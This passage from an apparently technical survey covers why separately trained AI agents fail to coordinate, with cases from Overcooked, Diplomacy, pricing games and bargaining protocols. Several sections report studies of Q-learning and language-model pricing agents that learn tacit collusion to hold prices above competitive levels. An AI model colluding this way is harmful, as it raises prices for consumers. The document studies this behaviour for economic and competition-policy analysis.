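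The same researchers then trained agents on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that many studies use to test coordination. Ten agents trained by ordinary self-play. Another ten also trained only by self-play, but their practice games started from situations taken from games between agents from different training runs. In a layout called Forced Coordination, this change raised the average cross-play score from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In another layout, Counter Circuit, it raised cross-play from 59 to 140 and self-play from 163 to 184.

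Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations causes most of the cross-play loss in Overcooked. This is convincing for Forced Coordination but less so for a third layout, Coordination Ring, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank only from 118 points to 71. Starting from a common pool of situations may also have pushed agents from different runs towards similar behaviour.

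Wider practice helped much less in most of the new layouts the researchers designed, where one player knows the recipe and has to communicate it to the other. In one of them, ordinary agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with others, and wider practice raised the cross-play score only to −55. The agents had invented private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, and practicing in more situations does not teach an agent what a new partner's signals mean.

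### Telling the causes apart

Overfitting, arbitrary conventions and normative disagreement can all produce a cross-play matrix with high scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere. Three tests help distinguish these causes.

| Test | Overfitting | Arbitrary conventions | Normative disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do compatible runs form blocks? | Not necessarily; even runs that reach the same outcome in training can fail together | Yes, by convention | Yes, by welfare function |
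| Does a little further learning help? | Yes, and practice in unfamiliar situations may be enough | Only if the agents learn a common convention | Only if one side learns to give way |
| Does a simpler class of policies help? | Yes, if it removes responses specific to the old partner | Only if it removes the competing conventions | Not while the policies can still express both norms |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. If every run has its own convention, the matrix has no blocks larger than a single run. Further learning with the new partner can repair any of the three failures, because the agents may reach a new agreement. Practice without that partner, as in the Overcooked experiment, gives better evidence of overfitting if it repairs the failure.

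In the single-round demand game, each policy names one number and observes nothing beforehand, so it is about as simple as a policy can be and never faces an unfamiliar situation. When two policies both demand 6 and fail to agree, the explanation cannot be that they overfitted to familiar situations and then met an unfamiliar one.

### How Q-learning sellers keep prices high

Sellers of similar products earn more if they all keep their prices high, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the others. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) tested whether pricing algorithms that learn to collude with one rival can also collude with another.

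Two sellers repeatedly choose from 20 prices. Each sees both prices from the previous round, so there are 400 possible observations. The sellers use Q-learning, with a table of 8,000 value estimates, one for every combination of observation and price. After choosing price *a* in response to observation *o*, a seller updates one entry:

Q(o, a) ← (1 − α) Q(o, a) + α [R + δ max Q(o′, a′)]

Here R is the profit from the round, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the prices *a′* that the seller could choose next. The factor δ discounts future profits, and α, set to 0.15, determines how much each new experience changes the old estimate.

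A seller explores by choosing a random price with probability e^(−βt) in round *t*, where β is 0.000004. That probability falls to about 37 per cent after 250,000 rounds, 2 per cent after a million and 0.03 per cent after two million. Training ends when neither seller's preferred choices have changed for 100,000 rounds, which takes over two million rounds on average. By then, the sellers rarely leave their usual prices, so many of the table's other entries depend on much older experience, from when the rival behaved differently.

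Eschenbaum and colleagues measure the result with a collusion index:

M = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (highest joint profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what the sellers earn in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The index M is 0 when they earn that profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist that owned both firms. If we treat competition as the disagreement point, 1 − M is the wasted-surplus rate. But when the sellers have equal costs, they have an obvious joint target and the main obstacle is the temptation to undercut each other, so the game is closer to a social dilemma than to a bargaining problem.

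Sellers that trained together reached an average index of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on their costs. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own price, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

### When separately trained sellers meet

The researchers then froze the policies and paired sellers from runs that differed only in the random seed. Collusion disappeared, and on average the sellers earned about the competitive profit. Letting them play until their prices settled made no difference.

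The same study's figure of 72 per cent comes from a different test, in which each seller met a rival whose costs differed from those of its training partner. It is the average fall in the index, measured by the proportional loss that Lanctot and colleagues had introduced. The index averaged about 0.80 in training across the eight cost levels, so these mismatched pairs had an index of about 0.22 and wasted 78 per cent of the surplus.

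Sellers did better against a rival with unfamiliar costs than against one just like their training partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that the seller with lower costs accounted for the higher values, so the average partly reflects one side's success. The index can also fall below zero, which means sellers lose more than the whole surplus. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found that independently trained Q-learning sellers could earn less than the competitive profit in this way if they did not adapt.

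Because the policies were frozen, each pair of prices led to only one next pair, so the researchers could follow any starting point until the prices settled or began to cycle. They compared two runs that had settled on the same high price. Every starting point led back to that price in one run, but some led elsewhere in the other. When the researchers paired a seller from each run, play could end in several places, and they report that none was the shared high price.

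In that last case, the two runs had learned the same price but responded differently to other prices. Each policy would respond to the shared pair of prices by repeating its own price, so new partners who started there would stay there. But the tests started from random prices, and the sellers could not reach that pair.

Each run's way of returning to the high price could be called a convention. Unlike the demands for 6 and 4, these conventions all lead to the same division of profits once the high price is restored, so neither seller has much reason to insist on its own. Overfitting is therefore a better description than bargaining failure, at least when costs are equal.

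### Whether more learning repairs the failure

When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the sellers keep updating their tables, without random exploration, profits rose above the competitive level within the first 1,000 rounds. The sellers eventually restored a fairly high level of collusion, but this took so many rounds that the researchers doubt it would be feasible in a real market.

Luo and colleagues estimate that recovery took roughly 40,000 rounds in earlier studies. They note that an Amazon seller that updates its price every 15 minutes would play about 10,000 rounds in three months, so 40,000 would take more than a year. At that speed, the original two million rounds of training would take 57 years, so a firm would want to train its algorithm in simulation first.

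This is more than "a little" further learning. It also doesn't establish the cause, since two sellers that learn together may be forming a new convention instead of filling gaps in their old policies. Comparing runs that had settled on the same price gives stronger evidence of overfitting.

Luo and colleagues also asked whether sellers would choose to collude if they could select both their pretrained policy and how fast it adapts. They looked for combinations of choices where neither seller would gain by switching. With both costs set to 1, sellers unfamiliar with each other adapted enough to get about 70 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profits within 10,000 rounds under one such combination, and about 50 per cent under another. When one seller's costs were a fifth lower, collusion did not persist despite adaptation, because that seller had more to gain from undercutting.

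### Sellers that cannot see their rivals' prices

Eschenbaum and colleagues also tried a simpler class of policies, in which each seller saw only its own previous price. This reduced each seller's table from 8,000 entries to 400. The sellers learned to keep prices high in only part of the cost range, mainly where costs were higher. But their prices against a rival from another run were almost the same as in training. Letting them continue to learn made the results worse.

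By the third test, this suggests overfitting. But the repair is drastic, because a frozen policy that sees only its own last price will produce the same sequence of prices from a given first price, whatever its rival does. It can't respond wrongly to an unfamiliar rival, but it also can't punish a rival that undercuts it.

For this reason, limiting what policies observe may not carry over to bargaining. It helps when policies react to irrelevant details of the old partner's behaviour, but it does not help them choose between incompatible shares. A negotiator that ignores its partner is in the same position as the agents in the demand game.

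### When failure benefits outsiders

The wasted-surplus rate measures only the players' losses. In these pricing games, the sellers' surplus comes from charging customers more, so a breakdown that returns prices to the competitive level benefits consumers. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should watch for firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, since a common design could allow collusion to continue when an algorithm faces a new rival, even if each firm trains its own.

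Real markets probably contain a mixture of algorithms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all evidence on algorithmic collusion comes from markets in which every seller runs the same algorithm. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several mixtures, using sellers based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. These sellers could revise their strategies during play, unlike frozen policies.

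| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learning seller | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language models, both patient | 21% |

Most of these differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle than two models of equal size. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning sellers disrupt collusion because they cannot interpret the language models' cooperative pricing. The price figures alone can't confirm this, since a Q-learning seller might also respond to that pricing by undercutting it.

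Some evidence suggests that algorithms raise prices outside simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose 28 per cent in local markets with two stations once both had adopted pricing software. Margins did not change at stations without a local competitor. The competing stations may have overcome the mismatch between separately trained algorithms, or never faced it. The paper also reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

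### How unequal sellers divide the profits

Sellers with different costs also face a bargaining problem. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) studies two firms that choose quantities of an identical product. The price is 91 minus the total quantity. Both firms started with a cost of 19 per unit, and the researchers widened the difference in six steps until one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 37. Joint profit is highest if the high-cost firm produces nothing, but without a side payment that firm would then earn nothing, so it has reason to want a different arrangement.

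The researchers compared the outcomes of Q-learning with several benchmarks and judged equal relative gains the best match. Under this benchmark, collusion raises both firms' profits above their disagreement profits in the same proportion. If the firms' costs are 10 and 28, they earn profits of 1,089 and 225 under competition. With those as the disagreement profits, equal relative gains would keep the ratio of their profits at 4.84 to 1.

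As with the egalitarian criterion, the answer depends on the disagreement point. Martin and colleagues also considered what each firm could earn if the other produced its maximum of 45 units. At the same costs, that gives disagreement profits of 324 and 81, a ratio of 4 to 1. Two principals who endorse equal relative gains could therefore still disagree about the split if they use different disagreement points.

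Equal relative gains with this second disagreement point predicted total profits best, with an average squared error of 654. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, using competitive profits as the disagreement point, came close at 823. An equal split did far worse, at 145,750. For total output, however, joint profit maximisation had the smallest error. The comparison did not include the Nash bargaining solution, which might have fitted better.

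The firms' profits were Pareto-optimal or close to it, which suggests that ordinary Q-learners can find efficient ways to share gains even when their positions are unequal. But the results are averages over 1,000 simulations for each set of costs, which can obscure incompatible divisions in separate runs, as in the demand game. The firms in each run had learned together, and a seller from one run might still clash with a seller from another.

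### One DORA agent among six others

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. In the no-press version, they can't talk to each other. All players submit their orders simultaneously, and each often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders to choose from. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. If the remaining players agree to a draw, each receives a share of the victory proportional to the square of the number of centres they control.

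In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. One neural network proposes promising orders and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. Each turn, the agent computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders. During training, it also searches for better orders by changing the orders of neighbouring units, and both networks learn from the results.

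The researchers trained DORA twice with different seeds and played one agent from each run against six copies of the agent from the other run. If the runs were equally good and their strategies were compatible, the lone agent would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. The lone agent from the first run scored 7.5 per cent (standard error 1.0) and the one from the second scored 3.2 per cent (standard error 0.7).

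A difference in strength cannot explain both results. If one run had produced a better player, that player should have scored above 14.3 per cent among six weaker ones, but whichever agent was alone did badly. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible equilibria. Players often need a temporary ally, and a supporting order helps only if it exactly matches the ally's move. Two players may have several good ways to combine an attack, but an agent that expects one of them gets no benefit from a partner that always uses another.

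This is good evidence that self-play can reach incompatible ways of playing Diplomacy, though these are only approximate equilibria. In a two-player version, DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players after a correction for luck, but an agent trained to exploit it won about 90 per cent of their games. Overfitting may also explain part of the loss in the seven-player game, because the lone agent faces positions that would rarely arise in play among its own copies. Two runs are too few to look for blocks.

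The results do not give a wasted-surplus rate because Diplomacy is zero-sum, with the seven scores always adding up to 100 per cent. When the lone agent scored 3.2 per cent, the other six shared the remaining 96.8, an average of 16.1 each. The points it lost through failed alliances went to its rivals. There is also no disagreement outcome from which all seven could improve. Measuring a particular alliance's surplus would require comparing its members' joint score with what they would have earned without cooperating.

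### Starting from human games

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from networks trained on human games. During self-play, it considered only orders that the original human-trained network proposed, and the researchers stopped training early. They compared it with DORA and with SearchBot, an earlier agent that adds search to a policy learned from human games. The table shows the lone agent's average score in each test.

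| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORA agents | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The human-started agent did more than three times as well as DORA among SearchBots, but it did poorly against six DORA agents. DORA did no better when the roles were reversed. The starting point therefore affected which partners an agent could work with, as well as how strongly it played.

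Some self-play made the human-started agent better at Diplomacy, but further training with its own copies gradually reduced its advantage when playing with others. Its score among SearchBots fell from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000. A version that also updated the network proposing its orders during training scored only 18.6 per cent after 300,000. The agent also scored lower when it stayed closer to human play. With the newly trained value estimates but the original human-trained network proposing orders in the test games as well as in training, it scored 25.7 per cent after 50,000 updates.

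## Flexible agents and the risk of being exploited

An agent with only one norm has no useful response to a partner that follows another. It may keep choosing a different concert from its partner, or punish the partner for behaving as the partner's principal intended. Stastny and colleagues propose giving the agent several norms and a way to switch between them. This prevents most breakdowns, but a partner that never switches can then get its preferred outcome every time.

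### How a flexible agent changes its norm

Stastny and colleagues call a policy norm-adaptive if it has at least two norms and a rule that selects one of them after every history of play, with each norm selected after some history. The definition doesn't specify what should prompt a switch, so a policy that alternated between two norms every round would satisfy it but be no better at settling a disagreement. Useful policies switch in response to what the partner does.

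Their example is amTFT(*W*), which extends the single-norm version of amTFT to a set *W* of welfare functions.

1. Before deployment, the agent learns a cooperative policy for each welfare function in *W*.
2. It starts play with one of them, chosen at random or by preference.
3. If the partner departs from that norm, the agent first checks whether the partner is simply following a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from *W* and follows whichever norm comes up.
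4. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The order of the two checks matters. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the single-norm agent went straight to punishing an inequity-averse partner that took a Disagreement coin.

The random draw matters too. Suppose two agents in Bach or Stravinsky can each follow either norm, and they start on different ones. If each always switched after a mismatch, they would swap norms every time and never match. If each draws at random, they have an even chance of matching every time. Assuming an agent needs one round to notice a mismatch, the expected number of missed rounds is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. With ten shared norms that all prescribe different behaviour, it would be 9. Stastny and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with a large set should favour the norms its partner is likely to hold.

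Experiments in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky tested several pairings of norm sets, with each norm in a set equally likely to be drawn. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no norm in common. The other pairings came close to the Pareto frontier, the payoffs at which neither agent can do better without the other doing worse.

The results for the asymmetric Coin Game are less clear. The table shows the NormalizedScores of all pairings with at least one flexible agent, again assuming that the rows of the published table represent the first seat. The last column is a benchmark, calculated from the scores of single-norm agents, for roughly what a flexible agent would score if it picked one of its two norms at random and never changed it.

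| First seat | Second seat | Score | Score with a random, fixed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Flexible | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Inequity-averse | Flexible | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | Utilitarian | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Flexible | Inequity-averse | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Single-norm agents scored only 0.12 when the first was utilitarian and the second inequity-averse. That combination could occur in three of these five pairings, where the flexible agents beat the benchmark by 0.2 to 0.4. In the other two pairings, switching made almost no difference.

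The lowest score, 0.69, is below the 0.82 that two utilitarians achieved. This may be because the flexible agent sometimes starts with the inequity-averse norm and takes a few Disagreement coins, and its utilitarian partner punishes it before it switches norms.

### Who gives way

NormalizedScore gives the maximum score to the best outcome under either norm, so it does not show whose norm prevailed. When only one agent is flexible, its partner's norm always prevails, because the flexible agent keeps drawing norms until it reaches its partner's and then stays with it.

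A player that replaces a single norm with a set containing it can lower its own payoff if its partner is flexible. In Bach or Stravinsky, a first player that insists on the utilitarian norm gets about 4 a round from a flexible partner. If it becomes flexible too, the pair ends up at B half the time and at S the other half, and the first player's average falls to 3. Stastny and colleagues write that such a replacement is a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that neither player loses, but this holds only when the partner has a single norm.

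The working draft makes this incentive explicit with a protocol for agents that can communicate before they play. Each principal trains one amTFT policy for every welfare function it finds acceptable. The agents then announce their sets of acceptable welfare functions. If the sets overlap, the protocol picks one welfare function from the overlap uniformly at random, and both agents use their policies for it. Otherwise, each agent uses a default policy.

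Stastny and colleagues tried this in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Each player's default policy followed the norm that gave it the higher reward, which was the utilitarian norm for the first player and the inequity-averse norm for the second.

| First player announces | Second announces utilitarian only | Second announces inequity-averse only | Second announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
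| Inequity-averse only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

(The draft's text gives 1.0 and 0.3 as the payoffs from a breakdown. The zeros in its table agree with the separate amTFT experiment, in which agents with rival norms never met.)

Neither player has a reason to announce only the norm it likes less. Depending on the second player's announcement, the first player earns 4, 2 or 3 by announcing both norms, and 0, 2 or 2 by announcing only the inequity-averse norm. The second player likewise does at least as well by announcing both norms as by announcing only the utilitarian one. Removing these two weakly dominated choices leaves a smaller game, in which a rigid player announces only its favourite norm and a flexible player announces both.

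| | Second player rigid | Second player flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First player rigid | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First player flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each player does best by being flexible against a rigid partner and rigid against a flexible one. In each of the two pure equilibria, therefore, one player is rigid and the other is flexible. The equilibrium payoffs are (4, 1) and (2, 2), the same two outcomes the players originally disagreed about.

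There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the second player is rigid with probability *q*, the first player earns 4(1 − *q*) by being rigid and 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) by being flexible. The two are equal when *q* = 1/3. The same calculation for the second player also gives 1/3. Both players are then rigid in one pairing out of nine, and bargaining fails in those pairings.

The players average payoffs of 2.67 and 1.33 in this equilibrium, twice what they would get by randomizing independently without the protocol. Two flexible players would do even better.

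The one-in-nine figure assumes that principals randomize in these proportions, but nothing makes them do so, so it is not a forecast. If each principal is confident that the other will be flexible, both will be rigid and every pairing will fail. The threshold is more useful to a principal, who does better being flexible if the chance of meeting a rigid partner is above one third and rigid if it is below.

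The threshold also depends on how much a player loses by giving way, and flexibility is hardest to sustain when it loses most. Suppose a player gets *a* under its own norm, *b* under its partner's and nothing if they fail to agree. In the mixed equilibrium, its partner is rigid with probability (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*). In this game, both players get twice as much under their own norm as under the other's, so the probability is 1/3. If each got 9 under its own norm and 1 under the other's, both would be rigid 80 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent of pairings would break down.

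Flexible agents do not risk being exploited in pure coordination games. The working draft applies a similar protocol to the game in which both players get 1 for matching on A or B. A player that announces both options gets 1 whatever its partner announces, so it loses nothing when its partner insists on A. A player that announces only A gets 1 or nothing, depending on its partner's announcement.

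Even so, Stastny and colleagues find announcing both norms intuitively reasonable in the bargaining game, because it rules out breakdown. They add that the choice is more complicated when the set of welfare functions is much larger.

### Problems with drawing at random

Stastny and colleagues point out that the protocol assumes the players accept equal chances, but the players will prefer different odds and so have something new to bargain over. The first player would like B to come up three times in four, and could argue for this because B has the higher total.

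A random draw can also waste part of the surplus when the frontier is curved, because the average of two efficient outcomes then falls inside the frontier. In the pie shared with a risk-averse player, a coin flip between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions gives the players expected utilities of 0.6424 and 0.5977. A fixed division that gave the first player the same 0.6424 would give the second slightly more, 0.5980. In Bach or Stravinsky the draw wastes nothing, because the frontier is the straight line between (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the average, (3, 1.5), lies on it.

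That loss is tiny because the two criteria nearly agree, and in some games there is no loss. Conley and Chakravorti (2004), in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, show that although randomizing between solutions is generally inefficient, a draw between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky is efficient in any Prisoner's Dilemma. In most negotiations, then, disagreement over the draw's odds is likely to be a bigger obstacle than its inefficiency.

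### A ceiling for agents that cannot be exploited

An appendix to the published study argues that no design can remove the trade-off between robustness and exploitability. Suppose the first player's policy comes from a pair π^w that is optimal under welfare function *w*, and the second player's comes from a pair π^w′ that is optimal under *w*′. Both pairs are equilibria, but mixing them gives a result that is not Pareto-optimal. Stastny and colleagues claim that each player's cross-play payoff then satisfies

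V_i(cross-play) ≤ min{V_i(π^w), V_i(π^w′)}

According to the appendix, a player that got more than this would have had a reason to leave one of the two equilibria. This argument proves only two of the formula's four inequalities. In the equilibrium π^w′, the second player uses its cross-play policy, and the first player can't gain by switching to the policy it brought from π^w. So the first player's cross-play payoff is at most what it gets under the *second* player's norm. Likewise, the second player's cross-play payoff is at most what it gets under the *first* player's norm. Equilibrium alone does not imply the other two.

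If each player carries the norm it prefers, its payoff under its partner's norm is the smaller of the two, and the formula is correct. Otherwise, the formula can fail. For example, consider a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which the players get 2.5 and 1.2, instead of nothing, when the first goes to S and the second to B. Meeting at B and meeting at S are still equilibria, and still the utilitarian and egalitarian choices respectively. If the first player is egalitarian and the second utilitarian, each goes to the place the other prefers, and they get 2.5 and 1.2. Under the formula, they could get no more than 2 and 1. This outcome also meets the appendix's condition, because alternating between meeting at B and meeting at S would give both players more.

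Under the correct version of the bound, if each player in the original game carries its preferred norm, the first can get at most 2 and the second at most 1. The share of rounds in which they meet is (V₁ + 2V₂) ÷ 6, which is then at most two thirds. Two equilibrium policies with rival norms must therefore waste at least a third of their rounds, however well designed they are. Because the payoffs are discounted, these shares give earlier rounds more weight.

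Flexible agents can exceed these ceilings. When a flexible first player meets an inequity-averse partner, it goes to S and the partner, as second player, gets 2, twice its ceiling. The second player's ceiling holds only if the first player's policy belongs to a utilitarian equilibrium. A flexible policy doesn't, because a partner that could have had 1 by following the utilitarian norm can get 2 by insisting on its own norm. Stastny and colleagues call such a policy exploitable. It may still be the best available reply to a rigid partner, as it is in the game of Chicken.

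The earlier result about policies that punish each other forever is Proposition 1 in the appendix. It requires that each norm has a deterministic optimal policy and that each player's minimax payoff is strictly below its payoff under the norm it prefers. Here, the minimax payoff is the lowest payoff a partner can hold a player to with one fixed action.

The proof first shows that at least one player eventually sees a forbidden move and starts punishing, because the mixed pair cannot reproduce either equilibrium. It then shows that the punished player must eventually start punishing too, because it is now getting less than it should under its own norm.

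The second step has a small gap. The assumption compares the minimax payoff with a norm's payoff over the whole game, but the argument depends on the norm's payoff from that point on. A norm could give a player a high payoff at first and only its minimax payoff later. If that norm also prescribed for the partner the same action that the partner uses as punishment, the player would see nothing wrong and never retaliate. Requiring the norm to give more than the minimax payoff at every stage closes the gap. Norms that prescribe the same move in every round, such as always B or always S, meet this requirement if they meet the original one.

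In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the minimax payoffs are the same as the ceilings, so the proposition adds nothing to the first bound.

### Leaning towards one's own norm

Stastny and colleagues suggest that a flexible agent could protect itself by giving its preferred norm a higher probability whenever it picks a norm at random. They warn that such an agent will do worse with partners that favor the other norm. The game Bach or Stravinsky illustrates the size of this loss.

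Suppose both players can follow either norm. A player that leans picks its favourite with probability 0.9, while one that doesn't lean picks each norm with probability 0.5. If only the first player leans, the two norms match with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The pair therefore settles as quickly as when neither leans, but on the first player's favourite 90 per cent of the time. If both lean towards different norms, the probability of a match falls to 0.18, and the expected number of missed rounds rises from 1 to about 4.5. The next table gives average payoffs per round over 20 rounds, the episode length used in the published study's matrix games, again assuming that the agents need one round to notice a mismatch.

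| | Second player draws evenly | Second player leans |
|---|---|---|
| First player draws evenly | 2.85, 1.43 | 2.09, 1.81 |
| First player leans | 3.61, 1.05 | 2.33, 1.16 |

Each player does better by leaning toward its favourite, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both lean than when neither does. With only these two options, weighted draws turn the bargaining problem into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents lose less than in a complete breakdown because they eventually settle. But a principal can make its agent lean further, until the agent always picks its favourite and is therefore rigid.

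An agent that guesses its partner's norm and accommodates it saves rounds, but Stastny and colleagues note that any agent that doesn't do the same can exploit it.

They also define higher-order norms, which govern how agents switch between ordinary ones. One example is "Draw evenly from the norms we share", and an agent could treat leaning as a violation of this norm and punish it. Violations would be hard to detect, however, because any single draw by a leaning agent could also have come from an honest one, and a negotiation may include only two or three draws.

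Two principals can also disagree about the higher-order norm. If one wants even odds and the other wants odds weighted by total payoff, their agents need another norm to choose between those. An agreement at any level would end the regress, and principals who can't agree on a division may well agree on a procedure. But a principal who can predict which division a procedure will produce has the same reason to argue about the procedure as about the division.

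### Bargaining over the bargaining solution

Economists have studied this regress since the 1980s as meta-bargaining. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme (1986) considers two players who each choose a bargaining solution, a rule that selects one outcome from any set of feasible payoffs. Each player demands what its own solution would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the players remove every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded, then apply their solutions again to the remaining outcomes.

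In the pie example, the first player's Nash demand of 0.667 and the second's Kalai-Smorodinsky demand of 0.382 were incompatible, so in a single round both players would get nothing. Removing the outcomes that give either player more than it demanded doesn't change the Nash solution, which satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the first player demands 0.667 again. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each player could get, which does change, so the second player now demands 0.356. In the next round it demands 0.344, and it gradually concedes toward one third, its share under the Nash solution.

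Van Damme allows only solutions that satisfy Pareto-optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and an axiom about how they respond to risk aversion. Among these, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining game. The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria depend on scale, so this result does not cover the norms in the amTFT experiments. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a different game that allows every bargaining solution and any number of players. This game also supports the Nash solution.

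This argument for the Nash criterion depends on van Damme's procedure. If principals accepted the argument, they could all train on that criterion and their agents would have nothing to disagree about, but other procedures favour other criteria. In Chun's 1988 modification, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is optimal. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai--Smorodinsky solution* (2003) reaches the same conclusion with a version that avoids some of the defects of Chun's. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies the procedure so that only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium. A principal who favours any of these three criteria can therefore propose a procedure that selects it.

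Van Damme's procedure can also leave gains unclaimed, as Naeve-Steinweg (1999) observed in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*. If the players in the pie example exchange solutions, their demands are compatible, so neither player has to concede and the leftover 0.049 still goes to nobody. Naeve-Steinweg proposed a modified procedure that leads to the same conclusions as the original.

Other procedures are designed to reach a compromise instead of picking a winner. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, give an example in which players with dual egalitarian criteria end up at the Nash solution. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, raise the disagreement point in stages until it reaches the Pareto frontier, so the final outcome is efficient.

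Even a procedure of this last kind can favour one norm. Suppose each stage guarantees each player the smaller of the two payoffs proposed for it. In Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian proposes (4, 1) and an egalitarian proposes (2, 2), so the new disagreement point is (2, 1). The utilitarian's proposal stays the same because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point. The egalitarian's does, because it seeks equal gains over that point, so it now proposes (2.67, 1.67). This raises the disagreement point to (2.67, 1), and repeating the process converges to the utilitarian's proposal of (4, 1).

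These procedures work only if both agents follow the same one and can apply their criteria to a changing set of outcomes. A policy trained for one game under one welfare function can do neither.

### Conceding only so far

An agent might instead cooperate with partners it recognises and protect itself from all others. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) describes such an agent for repeated games where the players don't know each other's payoffs. Its first moves are a handshake, a sequence of actions that encodes its payoffs. If the partner's moves also form a valid code, both follow a convention that assigns an efficient equilibrium to every combination of payoffs. If they don't, or if the agent later does much worse than it should under the convention, it switches to a learning rule with low regret, which earns nearly as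 much as the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.

A low-regret agent avoids wasting opportunities, but a stubborn partner can still exploit it. If a partner always goes to S, the best single action is S, so a first player with low regret will learn to go to S and accept 2. Loftin and colleagues use this effect in designing agents that imitate a population's members until play is close to efficient, then commit to that arrangement, leaving a low-regret partner no better option than to keep to it. The handshake is also an arbitrary convention that an agent from outside the population would not know.

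*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the strongest guarantee. It studies players that submit computer programs able to read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gets anything. Bargaining can still fail when the programs can read each other's code. If each side expects the other's program to give in to one that always insists on its side's preferred slot, both will submit programs that insist.

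DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. Each program computes the outcome if both sides used their default programs. If that outcome is inefficient, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both sides picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both sides use their defaults.

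At this stage, a player can add outcomes without weakening its position if they improve its own payoff and raise its partner's only to the partner's minimum, which is the lowest payoff the partner gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each side, which the third slot provides. These additions give the partner no new reason to hold out, because none is better for it than its worst efficient deal. If the player offered more, the partner might refuse the player's favourite outcome in order to get the new one.

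In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the minimums are 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, the same as the ceilings for rigid policies. Suppose two rigid players would otherwise get nothing. The first can safely offer any outcome that gives itself at least 2 and the second player exactly 1. The second can safely offer any outcome that gives itself at least 1 and the first player exactly 2. The only outcome in both sets is (2, 1), which they could reach with a shared random draw that sends both to B a third of the time, both to S a third of the time, and to different concerts otherwise. This is much better than nothing, but it still wastes a third of their rounds. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly.

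The guarantee assumes that each player is certain its partner will not withdraw its own offers in response to the extra ones. The result also shows only that a player loses nothing by making extra offers, so the researchers assume that indifferent players will make them. They leave open which plausible beliefs would violate their assumptions.

Access to code is the harder requirement for agents from separate developers to meet. Loftin and colleagues expect that agents built by different companies will not have access to each other's source code. Without it, an agent could still offer to accept its minimum, but it would have to make the same offer to every partner. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that such an offer is no longer safe, because the selection rule may pick the minimum even when the partner would have agreed to something better.

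## Whether shared data gives separately trained agents a common norm

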